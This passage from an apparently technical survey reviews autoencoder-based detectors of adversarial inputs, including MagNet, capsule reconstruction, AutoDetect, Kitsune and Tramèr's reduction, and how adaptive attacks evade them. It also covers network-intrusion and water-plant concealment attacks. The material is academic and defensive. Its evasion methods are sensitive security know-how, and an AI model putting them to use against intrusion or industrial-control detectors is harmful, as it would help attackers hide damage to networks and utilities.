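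Hsu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information*, got lower figures with attackers who were just as oblivious. They also tried the *elastic-net attack* (EAD), which adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute pixel changes and so tends to concentrate the alteration in fewer pixels. These are MagNet's accuracies in their tests, in per cent:

| Confidence κ | Digits, Carlini–Wagner | Digits, EAD | Photographs, Carlini–Wagner | Photographs, EAD |
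|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7 | 78.1 | 80.1 | 70.7 |
| 10 | 91.5 | 11.7 | 50.3 | 26.4 |
| 20 | 91.4 | 12.1 | 48.0 | 26.8 |
| 40 | 98.5 | 33.1 | 72.3 | 45.3 |

Their photograph classifier was less accurate on normal images than Meng and Chen's (86.9% against 90.6%), but that difference can hardly explain a drop from above 80% to about 50%. The EAD results are worse for MagNet because an attacker can switch to a different measure of the alteration's size without knowing that a detector exists.

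Hsu and colleagues then added a detector that compares the classifier's outputs on the image and its copy using mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one output from the other. On digits, the detector raised accuracy against EAD at κ = 10 from 11.7% to 44.0%. On photographs, it never added more than 3.8 percentage points. They suspect this is because their image generator, which the method needs to estimate mutual information, produced much better digits than photographs.

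### Hiding the choice of autoencoder

Meng and Chen acknowledge that MagNet does not withstand a white-box attacker. An autoencoder followed by a classifier is a larger classifier, so the attacker can use the same methods used against a classifier alone. When Meng and Chen ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with knowledge of the reformer, every altered image it produced fooled the system.

They proposed a defence against grey-box attackers instead, taking the idea from cryptography, in which security depends on a secret key. The defender trains several autoencoders and picks one at random at run time. To keep the autoencoders from being too similar, training minimises

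Σᵢ MSE(x, aeᵢ(x)) − α Σᵢ MSE(aeᵢ(x), average of all the copies)

where aeᵢ(x) is the copy from autoencoder i. The first sum rewards accurate copies, and the second rewards copies that differ from the average one. A larger α makes the autoencoders more diverse but less accurate.

Meng and Chen tested eight autoencoders on photographs. Accuracy was practically zero when MagNet used the same autoencoder that the attacker had optimised the image against, and above 90% when it used a different one. When MagNet chose an autoencoder at random, accuracy was about 81%, which is the basis for their claim that diversity raises accuracy from 0% to 80%.

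The attacker guesses wrong seven times out of eight, and accuracy after a wrong guess is typically 92.5%, so wrong guesses alone account for about 81 percentage points of that figure. An attacker who optimised an image against all eight autoencoders at once would not need to guess. Meng and Chen recognise that an attacker would have to do this, but they tested only attacks on one autoencoder at a time, and later attackers defeated MagNet.

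The experiment also did not use reconstruction error to detect altered inputs. The Carlini–Wagner attack could handle only one network, so Meng and Chen removed the detectors and kept the reformer. To compensate, they ran the attack only at a confidence of zero. The 80% therefore measures how well randomly chosen reformers restored the right label on photographs with low-confidence alterations.

### Rebuilding the image from its predicted class

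*DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) proposed a detector that checks whether an image looks like the class the classifier assigned to it. This method does not require altered images to lie off the data manifold.

They used a capsule network. Each unit in an ordinary neural network outputs one number, while a capsule outputs several. The final layer has one capsule for each class. The overall size of a capsule's output indicates how strongly the image matches that class, and the individual numbers describe features of this particular example, such as the slant of a digit. Detection works as follows:

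1. The network classifies the image by finding the capsule with the largest output.
2. The program sets the outputs of all the other class capsules to zero.
3. A decoder draws an image from the numbers that remain.
4. The program flags the input if its Euclidean distance from this drawing exceeds the 95th percentile of the distances on normal validation images.

If an attacker makes the network classify a 6 as a 1, the decoder receives only the description of a 1. The reconstruction then looks more like a 1 than the input does, which increases the distance between the two. A large error indicates a mismatch between the image and the predicted label, so in principle the method could catch the altered 6 even if it lay on the manifold of normal digits.

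Qin and colleagues tested the method more fully in 2019. They compared the capsule network with two ordinary convolutional networks of the same size. The first divides its last hidden layer into one group per class and gives the decoder only the predicted class's group. The second gives the decoder the whole layer, as in a plain autoencoder. Their main measure was the *undetected rate*, the share of all attempted attacks that both fool the classifier and escape detection. If an attack fools the classifier half the time and the detector catches four-fifths of those successes, the undetected rate is 10%.

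The table shows undetected rates in per cent, with about 5% false alarms. The attacker tries to make the classifier choose a particular wrong class and makes no attempt to lower the reconstruction error. PGD, short for projected gradient descent, is another iterative gradient attack:

| Images and attack | Capsule network | Convolutional, predicted class only | Convolutional, whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
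| Handwritten digits, PGD | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Handwritten digits, Carlini–Wagner | 2 | 8 | 47 |
| Clothing, PGD | 10 | 28 | 19 |
| Clothing, Carlini–Wagner | 26 | 37 | 81 |
| House numbers, PGD | 46 | 90 | 86 |
| House numbers, Carlini–Wagner | 90 | 93 | 94 |

Rebuilding from the predicted class greatly improved detection of the Carlini–Wagner attack on digits and clothing, but among the convolutional networks it slightly worsened detection of PGD on clothing and house numbers. More seriously, all three detectors missed nearly all the adversarial inputs in the last row. Qin and colleagues attribute this to using pixel distance as a stand-in for visual similarity, which works less well for colour images. They also expect difficulties with more complex photographs, because a description of one object doesn't contain all the information needed to reconstruct the background.

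The method did well on digits with ordinary corruptions, such as blur, fog or added lines. When the contrast was altered, however, 49% of the images both fooled the convolutional network that uses the whole layer and went undetected. The figure was 33% for the convolutional network that uses only the predicted class and zero for the capsule network. These failures would fit the tendency of faint images to have low reconstruction errors.

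In a follow-up, *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020) found that a single error threshold was not enough and added two checks that need no threshold. The first reconstructs the image from each class capsule and flags the input if the predicted class does not give the closest reconstruction. The second classifies the reconstruction and flags the input if the label changes. This second check resembles MagNet's divergence detector, but it requires extra training to make reconstructions keep their class. Without that training, it flagged 33% of normal photographs.

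On CIFAR-10, with a 5% false alarm rate, 4.6% of Carlini–Wagner attacks both fooled the classifier and escaped all three checks. The rate was 28.9% for an attack that Qin and colleagues designed to evade the checks, compared with about 98% for two other detection methods facing attacks designed against them. The 28.9% rate was low in large part because the classifier was hard to fool. The attack fooled it only 46.8% of the time, and more than 60% of those successful attacks escaped detection.

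They argue that some undetected attacks, which they call "deflected", should not count as failures of the defence because the altered image has come to look like the class the attacker wanted. In a test with images of house numbers, five people labelled each image. The attacker did not know the real network's parameters, so created the attacks using a substitute network with the same design. People chose the attacker's class for 69.7% of the undetected attacks on the capsule network, but for only 14.3% of successful attacks on an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the altered images did not reliably resemble the intended class.

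### Looking for the largest local error

An adversarial patch, such as a colourful square, heavily alters a small part of an image. Averaging the reconstruction error over the whole image can hide the patch, just as it can hide a scratch on a factory part, because so few pixels are affected. A 25 by 25 pixel patch takes up only 0.6% of a 320 by 320 pixel image.

Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDetect*, therefore use the same remedy as for scratches, the largest local error. They average the error within a square window, which they call a slice, at every possible position and take the highest average as the anomaly score. (*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) also uses the location of the error, measuring how much of it falls on the features that record the time between network packets.)

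Liezenga and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the slice errors of clean validation images and recommend setting the threshold at its 95th percentile or higher. That threshold suits a single slice, but each image has more than 87,000 slices, so it would be safer to base the threshold on the largest error in each clean image, as it was for the machine with 100 sensors. The AUCs in their main results do not depend on the threshold.

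They tested the method on *data poisoning*, in which an attacker tampers with training data. The attacker adds a patch to some of the training pictures for an object detector, a model that finds and labels objects, and changes the labels. The finished model may then mislabel objects whenever the patch appears. AutoDetect screens the pictures before training. The test data contained each picture twice, with and without a 25 by 25 patch in a random place:

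| Method | MS COCO | VOC2007 | Military and civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.970 | 0.941 |
| PAD (finds and removes patches) | 0.633 | 0.725 | 0.902 |
| PaDiM (industrial inspection) | 0.637 | 0.555 | 0.538 |
| TRACE (uses the object detector) | 0.924 | 0.939 | not tested |

The figures for TRACE come from its own paper. Three other industrial inspection methods scored about 0.5 on MS COCO, no better than guessing. Liezenga and colleagues suggest that such methods suit sets of very similar pictures, whereas MS COCO and VOC2007 contain many kinds of everyday scenes.

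AutoDetect had an advantage in this test because its slices were exactly the size of the patches. With the same slices, the AUC on MS COCO fell to 0.802 for patches 20 pixels wide, 0.527 for 15 pixels and 0.503 for 10 pixels. A 10-pixel patch fills only 16% of such a slice. Matching the slices to the 10-pixel patches raised the AUC only to 0.632. For patches larger than the slices, the AUC stayed between 0.938 and 0.952.

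A checkerboard patch was the easiest to detect, and a picture of a banana with a white border was the hardest. Liezenga and colleagues think this is because the checkerboard has stark contrasts that are rare in real scenes. They trained the autoencoder only on MS COCO, yet it also worked on vehicle pictures from another source. These results suggest that the score may partly measure local contrast rather than whether something is foreign to the scene. Comparing the score with a simple contrast measure would have helped to separate the two.

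The attackers in these tests were oblivious, meaning they used three fixed patches and did not adjust them to lower AutoDetect's score. The researchers inserted the patches digitally, so it is unclear how well the method would detect a printed patch on a real vehicle. They did not test small changes spread across a whole picture, and they do not expect AutoDetect to do well on poisoning attacks that use no patch.

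## What happens when the attacker takes the detector into account?

An attacker who knows about the detector has to change the classifier's answer while keeping the reconstruction error below the threshold. This is only slightly harder than fooling the classifier alone if the classifier makes mistakes on inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs well.

### The price of evasion in two dimensions

The thermometer detector has no reconstruction error on pairs of equal readings, which lie on the line x₁ = x₂. Suppose a classifier uses the same readings to label a room cool or warm. It labels the room warm when x₁ + 2x₂ is above 3, which for equal readings means above 1 degree. The correct boundary is 1.2 degrees, so the classifier mislabels every room between 1 and 1.2 degrees as warm.

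The attacker starts from (0.9, 0.9), where x₁ + 2x₂ is 2.7, and can reach the classifier's boundary in two ways:

| Change | Ends at | Length | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | (0.96, 1.02) | 0.134 | 0.0009 |
| Along the line x₁ = x₂ | (1, 1) | 0.141 | 0 |

Moving along the line requires a change about 5% larger than the shortest one and leaves no reconstruction error. In this example the attacker would not need to do that, because the shortest change leaves an error of 0.0009, far below the 0.01 of an ordinary pair such as (1.1, 0.9).

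In general, staying on the line multiplies the length of the change by 1/cos θ, where θ is the angle between the line and the shortest path to the boundary. Here θ is about 18 degrees. Suppose a second classifier has the boundary x₁ − 0.8x₂ = 0.2, which crosses the line at the same point, (1, 1). The shortest change from (0.9, 0.9) is then only 0.016 long, and staying on the line requires a change nine times as long. This larger multiple doesn't mean a better defence, because an attacker who stays on the line needs the same change of 0.141 for both classifiers. The multiple is large only because the second classifier was so easy to fool without a detector.

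### Attacking MagNet through copies of it

Meng and Chen had tested MagNet's random choice of autoencoder only against images optimised for one autoencoder at a time. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked many at once. Their grey-box attacker knows the classifier but not the weights of the defender's 16 autoencoders, so he trains 32 of his own. He then searches for an altered image x′ that minimises

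‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ_c(x′) + d · ℓ_d(x′)

The first term keeps the alteration small. The second adds up, over the attacker's own reformers, how far the wrong class he wants is from winning on the copy. The third is

ℓ_d(x′) = Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

where Dⱼ is the score of detector j and τⱼ its threshold. This term is zero once every detector passes the image, so the attacker wastes no effort on lowering scores that are already low enough. A search finds suitable values for the constants c and d.

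The attack relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool another that does the same job. To leave a margin, Carlini and Wagner set their own detectors to flag 1% of normal images, whereas the real ones flag 0.1%. They also required the wrong class to win by a little more than necessary. These are the results for the first 1,000 test images, with a random wrong class as the target for each:

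| Images | Defence | Successful attacks | Mean length of the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | None | 100% | 1.64 |
| Handwritten digits | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| Photographs | None | 100% | 0.30 |
| Photographs | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

With MagNet in place, the attacker therefore needed alterations 37% longer on digits and 50% longer on photographs. Each photograph here has 3,072 numbers, so an alteration of length 0.45, spread evenly, changes each number by about 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if the autoencoder removed the whole alteration, the mean squared error would typically rise by less than 0.0001. Carlini and Wagner did not tune their settings, so a more careful attacker could probably succeed with shorter alterations.

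(They had to rebuild the photograph version of MagNet from its description, because the published code did not include it.)

### Passing a detector without knowing about it

Some attackers can evade MagNet without knowing it exists. Hsu and colleagues' results already showed that it handled the elastic-net attack badly. Lu, Chen and colleagues examined why, and whether a stronger MagNet would help, in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018).

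The elastic-net attack adds one operation to each step of the Carlini–Wagner attack. It restores a pixel to its original value if the pixel's total change so far is no more than a constant β, and shrinks larger changes by β. This removes small changes to unimportant pixels, and Lu and colleagues argue that the concentrated changes that remain transfer better to the defended network. At its most successful setting, the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack got 10% of digits and 52% of photographs past MagNet. The elastic-net attack got about 90% of digits and 80% of photographs past it.

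They then added two divergence detectors, widened the autoencoders' layers from 3 filters to 256, or did both. These are the elastic-net attack's best success rates on digits:

| Version of MagNet | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Default | 90.2% |
| Extra detectors | 55.6% |
| Wider autoencoders | 94.3% |
| Both | 66.3% |

The extra detectors helped, though more than half of the attacks still succeeded. The wider autoencoders improved the defence against the ordinary attack but not against this one. On photographs, widening them raised the attack's best success rate from 79.8% to 93.7%. This may be because a network that copies images more faithfully also keeps more of the alteration, but Lu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

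These results have two limitations. Lu and colleagues could not reproduce the strong defence that Meng and Chen had reported and used a MagNet they trained themselves. Several of their figures for the size of the alterations to digits are also mathematically impossible, because the sum of absolute changes is smaller than the Euclidean length, so it is hard to judge how visible the alterations were.

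### Do adversarial examples leave the data manifold?

Researchers can directly check whether an adversarial alteration moves an input off the surface of normal data only if they know that surface. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset with a known surface by shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. A known formula generates every possible image in the dataset, so they could search for the point on the surface closest to any altered image.

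For ordinary adversarial examples, that point was almost always the original image, so the alteration had moved the image almost perpendicularly away from the surface. A rougher test on handwritten characters, which used each image's 50 nearest neighbours to approximate the surface, gave the same result. This supports MagNet's premise, at least for attackers who don't try to stay on the surface.

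But adversarial examples also exist on it. Stutz and colleagues found them by altering the latent code z instead of the pixels. Their attack looks for a small change ζ that makes the classifier f misclassify the decoded image:

maximise the classifier's loss on f(dec(z + ζ)), with no number in ζ larger than 0.3

One study trained a separate decoder for each class, so that a decoded 8 should still be an 8. The resulting adversarial images looked like plausible variations rather than noise, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar. They were significantly harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples and usually required larger changes to the pixels.

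Stutz and colleagues argue that adversarial inputs on the surface are simply mistakes on normal data, like the rooms between 1 and 1.2 degrees. They found that training the classifier on more images made attacks on the surface succeed less often but hardly changed the success rate of ordinary attacks. A perfect model of normal data would therefore be a useful defence, because the attacker could exploit only the classifier's ordinary mistakes. A real autoencoder leaves the attacker more options, since it also accurately reconstructs many inputs that lie off the surface and its threshold allows some error.

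Those ordinary mistakes can be so rare that even a very large test set contains none. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but an attack that could move only along the sphere found errors. These errors were on average 0.18 from a random starting point on the inner sphere, while the two closest points in a random sample of 10,000 were 1.25 apart.

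They proved that for this dataset the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where p is the accuracy on the inner sphere, n the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With 500 dimensions and an accuracy of 99%, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in 10 million raises it only to 0.23. This applies to any classifier, however it works. A detector that measures distance from the spheres could not help, because these errors lie exactly on them.

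No equally strict limit holds for images of handwritten digits. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data but lay at an average distance of 6.59. Their real network had a slightly lower error rate, 0.7%, but an average distance of only 1.3. A classifier for digits could therefore become much harder to attack without making fewer ordinary mistakes.

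A linear detector allows a more practical test because the surface it has learned is the subspace of the leading principal components. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), a survey of ten detectors, examined a finding that adversarial images make unusual use of the last components. This was true for digits, but only because the border pixels of a digit image are almost always black and an ordinary attack lightens them slightly. The finding did not hold for photographs. When Carlini and Wagner restricted the attack to the leading components, the detector missed the altered digits.

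They also tried projecting each digit onto the leading components before classifying it, as a linear reformer would. The system was no harder to fool than an ordinary convolutional network. Good results on digits are therefore weak evidence for any detector that could be reacting to the black border.

### Why robust detection is almost as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that being allowed to reject an altered image, instead of having to label it correctly, gives only a limited advantage. He treats the detector and the classifier as one system that outputs either a label or a rejection. The system is *robust* on an input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. Rejecting the unaltered x counts as a failure, so a system that rejects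 everything is not robust on any input.

The theorem says that if such a system has an error rate of α on unaltered inputs and fails to be robust at distance ε on a share β of them, we can build a classifier without a reject option whose error rate is at most α and which fails to be robust at distance ε/2 on at most a share β. The distance can be any metric. The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detection system on the input, and output its label if it gives one.
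2. If it rejects the input, search for any input within ε/2 that it accepts, and output the label of that one.
3. If there is none, output a random label.

Suppose the system is robust on x, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2. If the system rejects the altered input, the search will succeed, because x is within ε/2 of that input and the system accepts x. Any accepted input the search finds is also within ε/2 of the altered input, so it is within ε of x. The system is robust at that distance, so the label must be correct.

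For example, let class A lie at 0 on a number line and class B at 10, and let the system accept only inputs within 1 of either. The system is robust to changes of up to 8. It rejects an input at 4, but a search within 4 of that input covers the range from 0 to 8, where all the accepted inputs belong to A, so the input can be classified as A. The same principle applies to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

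Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detection system that is robust at ε. The system rejects an input whenever the classifier gives a different label to some other input within ε/2. It may be less accurate than the classifier on unaltered inputs, because it rejects those that the classifier labels correctly but not robustly.

The reduction does not give a practical classifier. With a neural network, step 2 means searching thousands of dimensions for an accepted input, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. So the theorem does not rule out that robust detection is much easier than robust classification with realistic computing power. Tramèr considers such a breakthrough in detection unlikely, because the constructed classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and the evidence suggests that a shortage of data, not of computation, limits robust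 classifiers.

Tramèr therefore uses the theorem to check whether published claims are plausible. A detector by Raghuram and colleagues (2021) missed at most 19% of altered photographs and flagged at most 20% of normal ones, and the classifier was wrong on 5%. These errors total at most 44%, so the system is robust on at least 56% of photographs against alterations of length up to 4. By the theorem, some classifier would be robust on 56% of photographs at length 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of was robust on 10%. The same detector's claim for digits covers alterations of length 8.9, which is longer than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could usually replace one digit with another.

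The results claimed for 12 of 14 published detectors imply, by Tramèr's theorem, a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. None of the papers mentioned this implication. Tramèr attributes the claimed results mainly to testing with fixed attacks, which are not adapted to the detector. The theorem does not cover adversarial patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size is not a metric.

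### What a fair test requires

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is completely specified, with the attacker restricted only by the threat model. If the defender then changes something, the attacker has to start again. The paper also suggests running several attacks and counting the defence as having failed on an image if any of them succeeds. If one attack fools the system on half of the images and another fools it on the other half, accuracy is 50% against each attack alone but zero against the two combined.

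Designing the attacker's objective takes as much thought as designing the defence, because a poorly chosen objective can make a detector look more robust than it is. One of the ten detectors in Carlini and Wagner's survey runs the classifier repeatedly while switching off random units (dropout) and flags inputs on which the answers vary. In their first white-box attack, Carlini and Wagner put this variation directly into the objective, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. The search for an alteration worked poorly because the objective's values differed so much in size. They then drew a set of networks with different units switched off and looked for an image that fooled all of them, which succeeded 98% of the time.

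None of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested withstood a white-box attack, and six were much less effective than their designers believed even against an attacker unaware of the detector. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the share of attacks detected at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and testing on more than digits. For example, one detector estimates how probable an image's internal features are. It worked on digits, but on photographs it scored the adversarial image as more probable than the original 80% of the time.

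By 2020, nearly all new defences were tested against adaptive attacks, but the tests were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked 13 defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed. Their attacks used no new techniques, and most were simpler than the ones the designers had tried.

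Roth and colleagues (2019) built a detector that adds random noise to an image and flags the image if the classifier's raw scores change too much. They reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. The attack they tested pushed the wrong class as far ahead as possible, which made the scores unnaturally extreme and easy to detect. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image from another class and altered the attacked image until its raw scores matched those of the ordinary image. The detector then caught 17% of the attacks, and none after they also averaged over the random noise.

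Roth and colleagues' detector was one of the two whose claims passed Tramèr's plausibility check. The check can expose an implausibly strong claim, but one that passes still needs to be tested against a strong attack.

Test results often reveal when an attack is too weak. An attacker who may change every pixel by half of the full range can turn any image plain grey, so if a classifier still does better than guessing, that is evidence of a poor attack. Tramèr and colleagues found this sign in the tests of a classifier based on a variational autoencoder. They recommend attacking the whole defence at once, including any step that cleans the image, and choosing an objective for which a better value always means a stronger attack. If the defence makes gradients useless, attacks that only observe its outputs may work better.

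### Does a higher cost help?

Defenders can reply that a detector is worthwhile if it forces the attacker to make larger changes. The table gives the mean Euclidean length of the alteration in Carlini and Wagner's two studies. APE-GAN, which they tested along with MagNet, tries to clean each image with a generative network:

| Defence | Digits, without and with | Photographs, without and with |
|---|---|---|
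| MagNet | 1.64, 2.25 | 0.30, 0.45 |
| APE-GAN | 2.04, 2.17 | 0.43, 0.72 |
| Probability of internal features | 2.05, 3.81 | no protection |
| Random dropout | 2.05, 3.68 | about 0.2, 1.1 |

People begin to notice an alteration to a digit at a length of about 3.8. On photographs, dropout made the alteration about five times as long, the largest increase in the table, but Carlini and Wagner say that people still cannot see it. As with the second thermometer classifier, the starting value was so small that a large multiple of it was still small.

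*Attack as Defense* (2021) proposes a detector that measures how easily further attacks can change an input's label, and argues that it makes evasion harder. An adaptive attacker can evade it by making the classifier more confident in the wrong class, but this takes large alterations, which the paper proposes to catch with a second detector. Combining the two is reasonable in principle, but the combination needs to be tested against an attack on both detectors at once, just as MagNet needed to be. Requiring larger alterations also doesn't help if nobody limits their size or looks at the images.

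### Randomness

If a defence makes random choices, the attacker can't know exactly which network he has to fool, but he can still find an alteration that works for most of the possible choices. Carlini and Wagner beat both dropout and MagNet's random choice of autoencoder this way. Dropout did make a white-box attack nearly as hard as a grey-box one. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner considered randomness the most promising direction for further work.

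The 2020 tests were less encouraging. Roth and colleagues' detector failed even in its most computationally demanding version, which used thousands of noisy copies of each image. Randomness also weakened the classifier based on a variational autoencoder, which decodes ten random codes for each class and computes a score partly from the reconstruction error. The scores varied so much that the classifier mislabeled the same unaltered digit 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit an image until the classifier made a mistake. Drawing more codes fixes this but slows every classification.

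### Rebuilding from the predicted class

Qin and colleagues' capsule detector is harder to evade in principle, because even an image that resembles normal data must also look like the class the classifier wrongly assigns it to escape detection. In their adaptive test on photographs, the undetected rate was 28.9%.

That figure is best read as a minimum, since a better attack can only raise it. Qin and colleagues designed both the detector and the attack, and all 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-examined did worse against an outside attacker than in their designers' tests.

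### Purification

A purifier tries to remove the alteration before classification, as MagNet's reformer does. The generative network in APE-GAN learns to turn adversarial images back into clean ones. Carlini and Wagner treated this network as the first layers of the classifier, applied their usual attack to the whole system and succeeded every time. The purifier made the alterations worse, increasing the average distance from the original images from 4.3 to 5.8.

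Diffusion-based purification replaces the single cleaning step with many. It adds random noise to the image, which should drown out a small alteration, and then recovers a clean image using a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise gradually. This makes the attacker's calculation much harder, because he has to work out how each pixel affects the final label through all the denoising steps and average the result over many random draws of the noise.

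The difficulty of that calculation can make the defence look stronger than it is. An attack that runs out of memory or uses too few random draws may fail even though a suitable alteration exists. A common shortcut is to run the purifier normally but calculate the gradient as if its output equalled its input. This often works for simple denoisers, but it is a cruder approximation for a process that redraws much of the image. A robustness figure for a diffusion purifier therefore means little without the number of random draws and the method used to compute the gradient.

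Purification has the same limit as detection. If an altered image looks like normal data, a perfect purifier would leave it unchanged. The autoencoder would return the thermometer pair (1, 1) as it is, and any further shift along the line, however small, would make the classifier label a cool room as warm.

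## How do these detectors hold up in security applications?

That depends partly on whether the attacker needs to lower or raise the reconstruction error. An intruder on a network needs malicious traffic to have a low error so that it passes as normal. A saboteur may instead give harmless traffic a high error, because operators who receive hundreds of false alarms will probably start ignoring them or raise the threshold. Some detectors of AI-generated images treat a low error as the warning sign, so a forger has to raise the error of a synthetic image.

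Raising the error is usually easier than lowering it. Suppose someone controls one of the two thermometers, the other reads 1 degree, and the threshold is 0.1. They can set off a false alarm with any reading that differs from 1 by more than about 0.63. To hide a fault, they have to keep the reading within about 0.63 of 1, and with more sensors it would have to fit many such relations at once. An intruder also has to make sure the altered traffic still does its damage, which someone who only wants false alarms can ignore.

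### Intrusions in network traffic

Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018), in *Kitsune*, designed an intrusion detector light enough to run on a simple router. For every packet, it computes 115 statistics about recent traffic from the same sender and between the same two devices. They describe packet sizes, packet counts and the delays between packets, over five periods from a tenth of a second to a minute. Detection then has three steps:

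1. The program sorts the statistics into groups that tend to rise and fall together. The user sets the maximum group size, for example ten.
2. A small autoencoder copies each group and reports the root of its mean squared error.
3. Another autoencoder copies the list of these errors, and its own error is the anomaly score.

The last autoencoder learns how the errors normally vary together. If two groups usually have large errors at the same time, a large error in only one can count as more suspicious than large errors in both. An attacker who lowers the error in one group may therefore raise the final score. Splitting the work among 35 small autoencoders also makes detection faster. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, it raised the speed from about 1,000 packets a second to 5,400.

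Mirsky and colleagues tested Kitsune on a network of eight surveillance cameras and on a household network where they had infected a camera with Mirai, a malicious program that takes over such devices. Kitsune trained on the first million packets of each recording, processing each packet only once. It outperformed two other detectors that also learn from a stream of data. On several recordings, it had a better balance of misses and false alarms than a Gaussian mixture that could process its training data repeatedly.

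One of their measures was the share of malicious packets caught at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a camera that sends 350 packets a second, the average for one of the camera models, would cause about 30,000 false alarms a day. An operator would have to group the alarms before anyone could look at them.

Kitsune assumes that its training traffic contains no attacks, so an intruder who is already on the network when training starts may escape detection. Mirsky and colleagues also warn that an attacker could flood the device with packets from random addresses until the stored statistics fill its memory, and they recommend limiting how many statistics it keeps. Such a flood produces a huge anomaly, but it still succeeds if the detector crashes.

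Researchers soon tried attacks developed for image recognition on Kitsune's autoencoders. *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security* (2019) distinguishes between hiding malicious traffic and making harmless traffic look malicious. It also notes that the usual requirement that alterations be very small makes little sense here, since nobody inspects network traffic bit by bit.

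The harder requirement is that the altered traffic must still work. A survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), lists a 2019 white-box attack on Kitsune as altering the feature vector (the list of statistics) rather than the packets. But an attacker cannot set Kitsune's statistics one by one, because delaying a single packet changes the counts and delays in all five periods at once. An attack on the feature vector can show that the autoencoders fail to flag some altered vectors, but not that any real traffic could produce those vectors.

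PANDA, an attack framework that Swain and colleagues presented in 2024, tries to close this gap. It turns 235 packets into a 235-by-235-pixel image, with one packet per row and one bit per column. The first 32 columns hold the time since the previous packet. The attack alters only these columns, so the addresses, ports and packet lengths stay the same, and a program can convert the image back into packets. The attacker knows the type of detector but not its weights, so he trains a substitute detector.

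*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (July 2026) describes a detector for this kind of alteration. The detector divides the reconstruction error in the timing columns by the error in the whole image, and flags the image if the ratio is at least 0.16. An error spread evenly over all columns would give a ratio of 32/235, or about 0.14. On traffic from household cameras, the average ratio was 0.037 before the attack and 0.32 after it.

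The test had 39,058 altered images and as many unaltered ones. The detector missed 111 of the altered images, a recall of 0.9972, and wrongly flagged two unaltered ones. On one device, a smart light bulb, recall fell to 0.28 for altered port scans and 0.24 for altered service detection, both of which intruders use to look for weaknesses. Because the detector missed more than 70% of the altered images from these recordings but only 111 overall, the recordings can have contributed at most about 150 altered images, too few to lower the overall recall much.

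The paper assumes that the attacker does not know about the new detector, and it includes no test against one who does. Such an attacker could try to add error in other columns. If the timing columns hold 32 of 100 units of error, adding 100 units elsewhere would cut their share from 0.32 to 0.16, but it would also double the total error, which the original autoencoder might detect. It might be simpler to keep the timing close to normal and alter other fields, which the paper mentions as a possible way around the detector.

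The altered traffic also may not have been evading anything. As printed, the attack formula changes each pixel to increase the reconstruction error, and the paper used the attack strength that gave the highest error. The autoencoder passes traffic with a low error, so an evasive attack would need to reduce the error. The formula may be a misprint. If it isn't, the attack increased the error in the same columns that the detector checks, so a recall near 1 is not surprising.

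The alterations also didn't survive well as real packets. Saving them requires rounding the times to whole microseconds and keeping the packets in order. After that, the reconstruction error was close to that of the original malicious traffic. The recall of 0.9972 therefore applies to images in a computer's memory. A second detector in the paper, a small autoencoder that receives only the timing bits, caught 98.6% of the altered traffic after saving. But saving had already undone most of the evasion, so the original autoencoder could probably have caught much of this traffic too.

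### Hidden attacks on a water supply

In a water plant, an attacker who opens a valve or stops a pump also changes the sensor readings. To hide the damage, he has to falsify the readings before they reach the detector, but he may control only some of the sensors. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) measures how much this limits him.

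Their main target was an autoencoder that averages the squared error over all sensors and over the last few time steps. Its threshold is the 99.5th percentile of the training errors. They tested it on a simulated water network with 43 sensors and on 82 sensors of WADI, the scaled-down water distribution system. They compared three kinds of concealment:

- *Replay* repeats readings from an earlier day and requires no knowledge of the detector.
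- A *white-box search* uses the real detector's errors to choose false readings within each sensor's normal range.
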